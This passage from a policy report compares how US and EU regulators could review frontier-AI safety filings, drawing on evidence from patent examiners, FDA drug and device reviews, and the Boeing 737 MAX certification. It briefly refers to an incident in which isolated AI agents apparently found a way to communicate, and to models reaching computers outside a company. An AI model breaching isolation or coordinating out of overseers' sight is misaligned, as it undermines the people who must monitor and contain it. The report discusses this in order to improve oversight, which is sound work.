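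A few more fields would probably make incident reports much easier to prioritize. An official needs to know whether the incident is over, whether the model reached computers outside the company, whether other versions have the same fault, and which safeguard failed. The first two fields would have placed the Hugging Face attack among the most urgent reports even though nobody was hurt. Companies could also send a one-line entry for each incident they considered and decided not to report. Officials could then pick a few at random and ask for details, which would make it riskier for a company to interpret the reporting threshold in its own favor.

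Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, and Cal OES may review them but doesn't have to. Some will be useless, but others could come from people with direct knowledge of an incident that a company didn't report, so it would be a mistake to leave them all until last.

### New York's register and 72-hour reports

New York assigned its filings to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on September 21, 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, identified the hire as deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. His compliance experience will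 help with setting up the filing system, but someone else will have to judge the quality of biology tests.

Large frontier developers must register by January 1, through a portal that DIGIT opened on November 10. Registration gives officials a list of who should be filing, so they can notice when a company has sent nothing. This is a small advantage over California. The few companies that meet the thresholds today are well known, but the list will become more useful as others cross them.

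Large developers must also publish frameworks and, according to Spangler, file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York's definitions, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), closely resemble California's, so an attack like the one in July might not be reportable in New York either.

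A 72-hour deadline suits a short notice better than an explanation, because by then a company can usually say what happened and whether it has stopped, but may not know why it happened. California allows up to 15 days and lets companies file an amended report later. The two deadlines would work well together if companies sent a short notice within 72 hours and an analysis within 15 days, with the same incident number on both forms.

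DIGIT must also publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. It will have some help from a separate enforcement unit, which the state's attorney general announced on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has also set up a research center to study whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). If its researchers could see the confidential filings, they could supply the technical judgment that a small compliance office lacks.

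Narayan proposed that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This seems a good idea for offices this small. Otherwise, officials in California and New York may read much the same summary from the same company without knowing what the other state asked. With a shared system, one state could concentrate on cybersecurity and the other on biology. The states would first need to agree on confidentiality rules, because both exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

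### Illinois and outside audits

Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's bill once had a similar requirement, starting in 2030, but legislators dropped it. Illinois does not yet appear to have published a filing form or said how many people will handle the filings.

An audit lets an understaffed regulator leave much of the reading to an outside auditor. An official might read a 20-page opinion instead of hundreds of pages of test results, and spend the time saved on the auditor's objections. But an auditor needs a standard to judge against. If a law lets the company decide what its framework contains, the auditor can check whether the company kept its promises, but has no agreed basis for saying that they were too weak.

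Auditors also need to be independent. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and the regulator would have to redo some audits to find out whether it did. Aviation regulators face a more serious version of this problem because they let manufacturers' own employees approve parts of an aircraft. In California, Newsom recently signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, and SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety.

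### How much detail the law should prescribe

The usual argument against prescribing the contents of a filing is that AI changes faster than the rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for this reason. Carnegie's analysis also warns that acting too early could lock in policies that don't work, but it considers waiting too long equally dangerous. It argues that SB 53 gets around this dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence.

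The July attack shows what a fixed form can miss. If officials had written a detailed list of questions when SB 53 became law in September 2025, they would surely have included biological weapons and hacking. They might not have asked whether supposedly isolated agents could find a way to communicate, which is how the attack began. In that case, companies could have answered every question without mentioning that weakness.

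To compare free-form filings, an official must first rewrite them in a common form. One company may set its threshold at helping a novice make a known weapon, and another at helping an expert make a new one, so the official can't directly tell which is stricter. The California legislature seems to have understood this problem. It declared in the law's opening section that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because not all developers were reporting consistently. The rest of the law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it.

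Carnegie's guide also lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of California's early choices. Its case for SB 53 supports more detail, because the law is meant to produce evidence that later policy can use. The "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended also needs usable evidence.

A regulator can standardize the headings without standardizing the tests, so these two arguments conflict less than they seem to. SB 53 lists ten topics for a framework and eleven items for a large developer's transparency report. Companies could use the ten topics as section titles, in order, and list the eleven items in a one-page table that gives the page number for each. They would remain free to choose their own methods and to add risks that nobody had thought of. This would take them perhaps a day. SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES impose a layout on documents that companies publish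 themselves, so the state would have to request the layout or amend the law.

California may go much further. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown.

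These proposals are not yet law. If they pass, reviewers will gain a standard to apply, but they will also have many more filings to review, too many for two people. An emergency shutdown should not be based on a summary that nobody has had time to question.

### Federal help and federal promises

SB 53 lets Cal OES or the attorney general pass incident reports to the federal government. The obvious federal reader is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center in the Department of Commerce that began as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is also small, so it could advise on a few difficult reports but not take over reviewing them for the states. The permission to share reports also doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, where two generalists would probably need the most help.

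In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A White House official complained to Spangler about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". A common form for California, New York and Illinois would address part of that complaint.

The White House has so far relied on promises from companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. Some outsiders already work inside these companies under private agreements, as METR does at Anthropic.

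Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a stricter arrangement in which a regulator approves each company's framework against minimum standards. At 300 hours per review, reviewing one framework from each of ten companies would take 3,000 hours a year, or a little over two reviewers, which is less than it would take to review Anthropic's thirteen models. The regulator could also reject a vague promise before the company could rely on it. Approval would cover only what a company intends to do, so someone would still have to read the reports on its models to learn whether it had done it.

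## Patents, medicines and aircraft: what happens when reviewers lack time

The hypothetical regulator above caught 80% of hidden flaws with a full review and 20% with a short one. Nobody has measured those rates for AI filings. But patent offices and medicines regulators have decided enough applications for researchers to see how decisions change when reviewers have less time. And after two Boeing airliners crashed, investigators examined in detail what one small office had missed.

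### Patent examiners who lose hours when they win promotion

A US patent examiner decides, among other things, whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a specialist. The law presumes that the applicant deserves the patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject the application has to grant it. A shortage of time should therefore lead examiners to grant some applications they would otherwise have rejected.

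Patent examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application. In that time they read it, search earlier patents and publications, compare what they find with the invention, write up any rejection and answer the applicant's arguments. The Patent Office sets the expected hours based on the technical field and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10 to 15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7 for the same application.

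Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used those cuts to measure how review time affects examiners' decisions. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012.

| Pay grade | Hours for a compound tools application | Hours for an AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points |
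|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

The office granted 68% of the applications in the study, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. The estimate falls to about 10 points when the analysis separates out the effect of years on the job, and Frakes and Wasserman report a range of 10 to 19 points.

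To test whether time was responsible, Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with their own earlier record. Comparing senior with junior examiners would not have settled this, because people who stay and win promotion may always have been more generous, or may have handled easier applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promotion shouldn't bring easier work. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at two things an examiner can't influence: whether the applicant had already filed abroad, and whether it was a large organization. Neither changed much with promotion.

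Frakes and Wasserman also had to separate the effect of time from the effects of experience and pay. Examiners are promoted at different speeds, and some raises don't change the time they get per application. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down again. If experience or pay explained the results, the rates would have kept rising between promotions. Examiners who had spent more than eight years at GS-14 had a grant rate over 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until the next promotion takes away some of the time they need.

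Promotion also brings more independence, which is harder to rule out as an explanation. Near the top of the scale, examiners start to sign off on their own decisions, and they may get careless when nobody checks their work. But grant rates also rose at the lower grades, where formal supervision stayed the same. Supervisors might have informally relaxed their checks after each promotion, but they would then have had to tighten them again as the examiner spent longer at that grade, which seems unlikely.

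### The flaws that hurried examiners miss

The decline in obviousness rejections is another reason to think that time was the cause. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers all of it. Rejecting it as obvious takes much longer, because the examiner usually starts with a document that covers part of it, finds others that supply the rest, and explains why a specialist would have combined them. As hours fell, the share of rejections based on obviousness dropped by about 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. The other kinds of rejection leveled off but did not decline. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they were searching less.

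The study's most useful result for anyone designing a submission may be that examiners short of time could still find a flaw visible in a single document, but less often found one that required combining several. AI filings contain many flaws of the second kind. For example, the Simula team's main criticism of Anthropic's June card depended on comparing the body of the document with its summary.

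Granting more patents would not matter if the extra patents were good. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar and the offices spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these patents. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be allowed by both offices than those the same examiner had granted at GS-7.

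A fall of 7 points in the average implies that the additional patents were much worse than the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers close to the measured ones, that an examiner grants 100 patents and 45 of them also succeed abroad. With less time, the examiner grants 125 from the same applications, and the success rate falls to 38%, or 47 to 48 patents. Only two or three of the 25 extra patents therefore succeed abroad. Failure abroad doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid, but it is a bad sign.

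Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. Applicants would wait longer, though, because an office with a fixed budget that doubles the hours per application can handle only half as many. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they later estimated that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation. They also found that applicants were no more likely to appeal a rejection from a hurried examiner, which fits the idea that lack of time mostly produces wrongful grants and few wrongful rejections.

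AI regulators work under a similar presumption. Under the EU Code and the three state laws, a company can release its model unless somebody objects, so an official who runs out of time has in effect let the model through. We can't use the patent results to estimate how much a lack of time would affect AI reviews, because a patent application describes one invention and a Model Report may cover a dozen kinds of test. But the results show that trained reviewers with stable rules missed more when they had less time, and AI regulators have few trained reviewers and no stable rules.

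### Medicines approved just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide most drug applications by a set date. The usual target has been ten or twelve months for an ordinary drug and six for one that promises a major advance.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the last weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at any other time. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the agency's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug.

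Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first of those figures is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. The design is also weaker than the one for patents, because nobody assigns drugs to deadlines at random. Difficult applications take longer to review, so drugs approved close to the deadline may cause more problems later because their applications were harder to begin with. The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and these should have included some of the hardest cases, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

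Staff at the agency challenged the study in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it. They disputed some of the data and reported no reliable difference in safety when they reran the comparison. Carpenter and colleagues defended the association. In 2012 Carpenter and three different coauthors published a longer study in the *American Journal of Political Science*. It again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. Since it had the same lead author, it isn't an independent replication.

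The evidence for the bunching is stronger than the evidence linking late approvals to safety problems. That link seems more likely than not, but the exact odds ratios deserve little weight. The deadline never forced the agency to approve a drug, because it could reject the drug or ask for more data.

Deadlines still help patients, who can't take a useful drug until the regulator approves it. A deadline for reviewing Model Reports would at least ensure that someone at the EU's AI Office opened each one by a certain date. It should probably be a deadline for sending the company questions. If the office had to accept or reject each report by then, it could end up hurriedly accepting several when companies released models in the same month. Staff at the US securities regulator have a similar busy season when annual reports arrive together.

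### Forty-five officials and 1,500 Boeing employees

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing's organization for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up that review, which included experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, after two 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, also cites the Transportation Department inspector general's slightly lower count of 42 people in the FAA office.

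Only 24 of the 45 staff were engineers, and six of those were senior. They checked the items that the FAA had kept for itself and audited Boeing's work on the rest. They also had to cover five families of Boeing airliner, with two technical staff for each, some of them new to the work.

The FAA at first delegated to Boeing about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the aircraft met the rules. It handed over more as the project went on, including safety documents for the software later implicated in both crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to delegation, provided the regulator stays closely involved, but it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, they were also supposed to try to settle a problem internally before taking it to the FAA's experts.

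### The scattered description of MCAS

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing added it to improve handling in certain high-speed maneuvers. During the flight test program, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the aircraft was behaving unacceptably near a stall. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

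The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the description of its design, logic and connections to other systems was scattered across several documents. This was because the 737 MAX was legally a new version of an older aircraft, and many of Boeing's submissions were revisions of documents for the previous 737. Boeing also discussed MCAS with separate groups at the FAA that had little contact with each other. An engineer would have had to collect the pieces to see what the software could do, which is the same kind of work that hurried patent examiners cut back on.

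Some of the documents were also out of date, because Boeing didn't update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers, and the information came too late for the agency to influence the design. The FAA's draft review of the process, written after the first crash, concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system, or its links to other systems, from the safety assessment alone.

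The rules for modified aircraft told reviewers to look at each change and the areas it affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS didn't affect it, so it fell outside the review. This made the dangerous interaction, the sensor's effect on MCAS, especially easy to miss. AI developers make similar comparisons when they report on a new model mainly by describing how it differs from an old one. A safeguard carried over unchanged might work less well in the new model.

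According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes from a 2013 meeting show Boeing employees worrying that calling MCAS a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name only inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. No senior officials attended the meeting.

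Boeing answered that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name, repeatedly and over many years, and had expressly called it new. This may well be true, and it doesn't contradict the committee's main point about how Boeing presented the information. A company can mention a system many times without making clear that it has become more powerful. The inspector general reported that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers therefore gave it no special attention.

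The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for settling how an unusual feature can meet the rules. The paper would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. This conclusion needs some caution, because missed warnings tend to be easy to spot once people know how an accident happened. Still, this use of the stabilizer was unusual enough that a good engineer could plausibly have asked about it.

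More engineers alone might not have been enough, because they would have received the same outdated papers. Some years earlier, the inspector general had also found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems. A single current description of MCAS, listing everything it could move and every sensor it relied on, would have helped even an office of 24. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made a similar recommendation. It advised the FAA to reject any functional description that a company had split among several documents, and to require companies to point out every change in function as early as possible, however minor the hazard first appears.

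An AI regulator could apply the same rule to safeguards. For each one, the company would keep a single dated page on what the safeguard does, which models use it, what it depends on and what has changed since the last filing. The EU Code requires a changelog for the Model Report, but an official would still have to piece together a safeguard's current state from several versions.

### The law Congress passed in 2020

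Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. They must also report later discoveries or design changes that would materially alter that information.

The Act kept delegation but tightened it. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical design feature, it has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency also approves the individual employees who will act on its behalf and can penalize a company for interfering with their work. Congress also authorized more money for engineers and other specialists.

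The Act directly addresses the problem of outdated MCAS documents by requiring companies to report changes. It seems to do less about scattered documents, because a company could disclose everything the law requires and still leave the FAA to piece the information together. Illinois's outside auditors will face some of the same pressures as Boeing's authorized employees. The state could copy the American aviation rules at little cost by approving individual auditors and making it an offense for a developer to pressure them.

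### Comparing reviewers across regimes

The staffing figures look easy to compare when they stand side by side.

| Reviewers | What they cover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US patent examiners, all fields | One application | About 19 hours each |
| US patent examiners, AI applications | One application | 45 hours at GS-7, 23 at GS-14 |
| FAA's Boeing office, all 45 staff | About 1,500 Boeing employees acting for the FAA | 1 to 33 |
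| FAA's Boeing office, 24 engineers | The same 1,500 employees | 1 to 63 |
| EU AI Office's safety unit, about 40 staff | The 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters expected | 3 to 8 staff per company |

These numbers misleadingly make the AI Office look far better staffed than the FAA. The FAA's ratio compares overseers with people who were doing reviews, so adding Boeing reviewers makes it look worse even if they make the examination of the aircraft more thorough. Nobody at an AI company approves documents on behalf of the AI Office, so its staff have to do all the official reading themselves. The FAA's ratio also depends on who is counted, and it nearly doubles if FAA staff who weren't engineers are left out.

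Hours per submission are a better measure than headcounts, but submissions vary widely in size. The Patent Office allows more than twice as long for a patent application on AI as for one on compound tools, and the 300 hours assumed for a full review of an AI safety submission would cover about 16 average patent applications. The consequences of a mistake differ too. A court can cancel a bad patent years later, at some expense, while a mistake about an aircraft or a frontier model may do its damage before anyone can correct it.

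Regulators could learn more by varying review time within one office, as the patent promotions did by accident. The AI Office might choose a few Model Reports at random each year, give each an extra 100 hours of review, and record what the reviewers find in those hours. A few dozen reports would give only a rough estimate of the effect of extra time, but it would be the first measured estimate for AI filings.

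## Medical devices in the United States: forms that reject incomplete applications

Most new medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission named after a section of federal law. In it, the maker must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Broadly, the new device must have the same purpose as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The riskiest devices generally need premarket approval instead, which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness directly.

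The FDA publishes how much staff time each route takes, a figure nobody has for AI filings. Its *Performance Report to Congress* lists 4,151 510(k)s received in the fiscal year ending September 2025, with an average of 104 hours spent on each review. Reviews for premarket approval took 2,077 hours each, but there were only 90 such applications. Most triage therefore happens by law, before anyone opens a file. Even so, at the 1,400 productive hours a year assumed earlier, the 510(k)s alone would occupy about 308 reviewers.

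The FDA aims to raise serious problems within 60 days and to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90. The 90-day clock stops whenever reviewers formally ask for more information and resumes when the company answers. A decision therefore takes about 141 days on average, and the company has the application for nearly half that time.

### Fewer staff and the same deadlines

The FDA's device center had 2,260 employees in 2024, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired many of its newer staff. An industry leader told BioPharma Dive that 230 to 240 people were fired, though the FDA later called many of them back. The firings included all three experts due at a meeting about a 510(k) for one lawyer's client. *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* (Bossetta and Orr, 2025) reported that the center lost about 200 more people on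 April 1, mostly administrative workers. Others retired early or found new jobs.

The health department would not give MedTech Dive a staff count for 2025, but the FDA report to Congress has a table of employees who must fill in timesheets. It lists 1,782 people at the device center on September 30, 2025, and no one there as exempt. The count is 21% below the 2024 figure, close to the 22% loss ProPublica reported in August.

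The April cuts mostly spared reviewers, but FDA scientists told Reuters that they were getting about twice as many reviews as before, according to Citeline's *HHS Restructuring And Job Cuts Could Weaken FDA, Experts Say*. They said they had shelved other work to meet their deadlines, including oversight of other reviewers. A lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads* (2026) said that letters about problems in 510(k)s had become less detailed, so companies knew that something was wrong but not how to fix it.

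The deadline figures barely changed after the staff cuts. The center decided 98.8% of fiscal 2024's 510(k)s within 90 days, and 97.9% of fiscal 2025's so far, according to FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). Average hours per review fell only from 106 to 104. That is some evidence that reviewers didn't rush, but fiscal 2025 began more than four months before the first cuts. Reviewers may also have met their deadlines by dropping work that had none, such as checking each other's decisions. If an AI regulator published only its on-time rate, outsiders might not notice that it had lost a fifth of its staff.

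Rebuilding will be slow because new reviewers need two to three years of training, a former official told MedTech Dive. The health department said the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but on March 25, 2026, the government's jobs site listed 13 FDA posts. By October the center's director was describing a "recruiting tear", according to *Tarver*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. According to an analyst's count in MedTech Dive (2026), clearance took an average of about 156 days in the first half of 2026, seven or eight days longer than before.

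### From a checklist to an interactive form

Until October 2023, most 510(k)s had to pass a "refuse to accept" check. A reviewer had 15 calendar days to go through a checklist of required parts. If something was missing, the FDA refused the application and told the company what to add. If the FDA missed the deadline, the application went ahead. The check was supposed to be purely administrative, but FDA Law Blog's *The Rise of eSTAR for Medical Device De Novo Submissions* (2023) noted that reviewers sometimes strayed into questions of substance.

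Since October 1, 2023, the FDA has required nearly all applicants to use eSTAR, an interactive PDF form that was previously voluntary. As the company answers, the form shows further questions that fit the device, and it marks each section as unfinished until the required answers and attachments are there. The company can therefore find most omissions before submitting.

Applications made with eSTAR skip the old checklist. FDA staff scan them for viruses and do a technical screening to confirm that the answers accurately describe the device. If a company ticked "no" for software on a device that runs on software, its application should fail the screening, because that answer would have hidden questions the company needed to answer.

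The form's fields, dropdown boxes and checkboxes also align with the memo template that device reviewers fill in, according to FDA Law Blog's *Electronic Submission Template for Medical Device 510(k) Submissions*. A reviewer who reaches the section on sterility, for example, knows where to find the company's answer. This may be the feature most worth copying for AI filings. A regulator could first write the memo it wants from its reviewers, then build the company's form from it.

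The compulsory form arrived on the first day of fiscal 2024, which makes a before-and-after comparison easy.

| Fiscal year | Stopped at the first entry check | Average review cycles | Average days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, mostly the old checklist | 20.5% | 1.67 | 141 |
| 2024, eSTAR required | 5.4% | 1.69 | 144 |
| 2025 | 7.2% | 1.69 | 141 |
| 2026, through June | 8.7% | Too early | Too early |

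The number of applications stopped at the entry check fell from 781 to 189 in a year, probably in part because companies filled gaps before they filed. But the old and new checks test different things, and the new one may be easier to pass.

Reviewers also seem to have had a lot of discretion under the old checklist. In fiscal 2023, the office for eye, breathing, ear and dental devices turned away 44% of applications, while the cardiovascular office turned away 10%. Such a wide gap suggests that the offices read the checklist differently, though makers of dental devices may well also send in weaker paperwork. In the first year of compulsory eSTAR, the rates were 10% and 3%. They have risen since, and so far in fiscal 2026 the cardiovascular office has turned away 12% of its applications, more than it did with the old checklist. The FDA figures don't show whether companies have become careless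 or screeners have become stricter.

Requests for more information did not become less common. Each formal request normally leads to another review cycle, and the average number of cycles stayed at about 1.7. In the office that used to refuse 44% of applications, it went from 1.76 to 1.79. Both entry checks were meant to admit only complete applications, so reviewers started from roughly the same point before and after the change. The flat average suggests that the FDA could drop the manual checklist without admitting noticeably worse applications. Suppose the checklist took two hours per application, which is a made-up figure. Dropping it would then save about 7,600 hours a year, the working time of more than five reviewers, minus the time spent on technical screening.

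Total time did not fall either. The FDA also calculates an official total by a formula agreed with industry, which rose from 127 days to 139, missing the year's goal of 124. The goal for fiscal 2025 was 112 days, but the draft of the next agreement would set it at 128 in 2028 and lower it back to 112 by 2032, MedTech Dive reported. The form has probably saved companies the weeks they used to lose after a refusal, but these totals never included that time because the FDA starts counting when it receives the version it accepts.

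### What a complete application can hide

Most complete applications still have problems. 510(k)s average 1.69 review cycles, so about two-thirds need a second cycle if few go beyond two. Of the 3,462 applications that the device center accepted from fiscal 2024, 566, or about one in six, ended without clearance. The FDA found 141 devices not equivalent to their predicates, companies withdrew 230 applications, and the FDA deleted 195, generally because the company had stopped responding. Some of the withdrawn applications may have been sound, since companies may have withdrawn them for commercial reasons.

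Researchers often use recalls to estimate how many problems reviewers miss, but recall rates are easy to misread. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021) found that the chance of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for devices cleared through a 510(k) and 32.0% for devices with premarket approval. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, and a fault in an implanted heart device is more likely to lead to a recall than a fault in a thermometer, so the higher rate surely doesn't mean that the longer review makes devices worse. Even the longer review misses many problems, though. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

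A fairer test compares 510(k) devices with one another. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., *JAMA*, 2023) examined 156 devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for faults that could well injure or kill someone. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had at least one predicate that had also had a class I recall.

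They also looked at the newer devices that had cited a recalled one. Predicates with a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched predicates without one to lead to a device that later had its own class I recall. The 95% confidence interval is 3.6 to 11.4, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is little doubt about its direction. In the same issue of *JAMA*, Everhart and colleagues found more recalls among devices whose predicates had recalls still open when the company applied.

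These studies don't prove that a bad predicate causes a bad device. Some kinds of device fail more often than others and tend to cite each other, and matching may not remove all of that difference. A recalled device may also have been repaired, which can make it a good comparison again. But the rules generally let a company cite a recalled device and still submit a complete application. A useful form would include a field for the company to state whether the predicate has ever had a serious recall and, if so, what the company changed to avoid the same fault. A clerk could check that the field was filled in, and an engineer could then judge the answer.

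### Small differences along a chain of comparisons

A newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Each new device may differ slightly from its predicate in material, power source or the part of the body it is used on, and after enough clearances the newest device may have little in common with the first. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, calls this predicate creep. It lists metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes among the well-known failures that researchers have partly blamed on predicate creep.

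Surgical meshes show how little public evidence there can be for a device at the start of such a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced which meshes descended from which and found 11 that each had more than 100 descendants. Mersilene Mesh, on sale since before 1976, had 183. Of the 11, two were so old that the FDA website had no safety information on them, and six had no summary in the FDA database, although the law required one. The summaries of the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and presented no clinical data. The FDA may hold more evidence in its private files, but an outsider could not have checked the evidence for these meshes, from which hundreds of later products descended.

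AI developers could build the same kind of chain much faster. Suppose a company may skip the full assessment if its new model scores no more than two points above a reference model on a test of dangerous knowledge. If each new model can become the next reference, the eighth could score 16 points above the last fully assessed model, although no report showed a rise of more than two. At one release every three weeks, Anthropic's pace in 2026, a company could release those eight models in about six months.

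Regulators can prevent this by requiring every comparison to be against a model that had its own full assessment. In the example, that would limit the total rise to two points. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule does this if the AI Office reads it strictly, and the mesh study is a good reason to do so.

The direction of the comparison also matters. Anthropic compared Haiku 5.5 with stronger models, and if every model in a chain is weaker than its reference, ability can't increase along the chain. A mistake about one model can still carry over to those that rely on it, so a regulator should keep a register of which models rely on which. If a reference model proved more dangerous than its developer thought, an official could then list every dependent model the same day. The mesh researchers had to reconstruct the equivalent links between devices from public records years later.

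### Two authors in one document

The FDA's cancer drug reviewers have tried another way to save time. Since 2018, a company applying to sell a cancer drug has been able to submit an Assessment Aid, a voluntary document based on the FDA's own review template. The company writes its position on each topic, and the reviewers add their assessment next to it. The FDA intended this to reduce the time reviewers spend on formatting and background, and leave more for critical thinking.

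One of the first approvals to use the Assessment Aid was for a wider use of the breast cancer drug Kisqali in July 2018. It came less than a month after the application. But the application was also in a second pilot, Real-Time Oncology Review, which let reviewers see key data before the company formally applied. That program also favored drugs with straightforward trials and results that were easy to interpret. For both reasons, it is unclear how much time the shared document saved by itself.

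A reader can see at once where the company and the reviewer disagree, and a blank space next to a company's claim shows that nobody has assessed it. An outsider given a 300-page system card and a separate memo would have to match the two by hand.

The FDA chooses the headings, but the company writes first and decides which result to lead with and which weakness to leave out. The risk is that a tired reviewer may comment on the company's account without asking what it omits. Boeing's early briefings had that effect when they presented MCAS as a minor modification. An AI regulator could reduce the risk with little extra work by having the reviewer look at the test results and write down five questions before reading the company's column. Any question the company hadn't answered would become a new heading in the document.

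### Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant

In June 2025, two months after the staff cuts, the FDA gave its employees an AI assistant called Elsa. The agency said Elsa could summarize reports of side effects, compare product labels and write code, and that staff were already using it to speed up scientific reviews. NBC News had just reported that a separate AI tool for the device center had trouble with simple tasks, including uploading documents.

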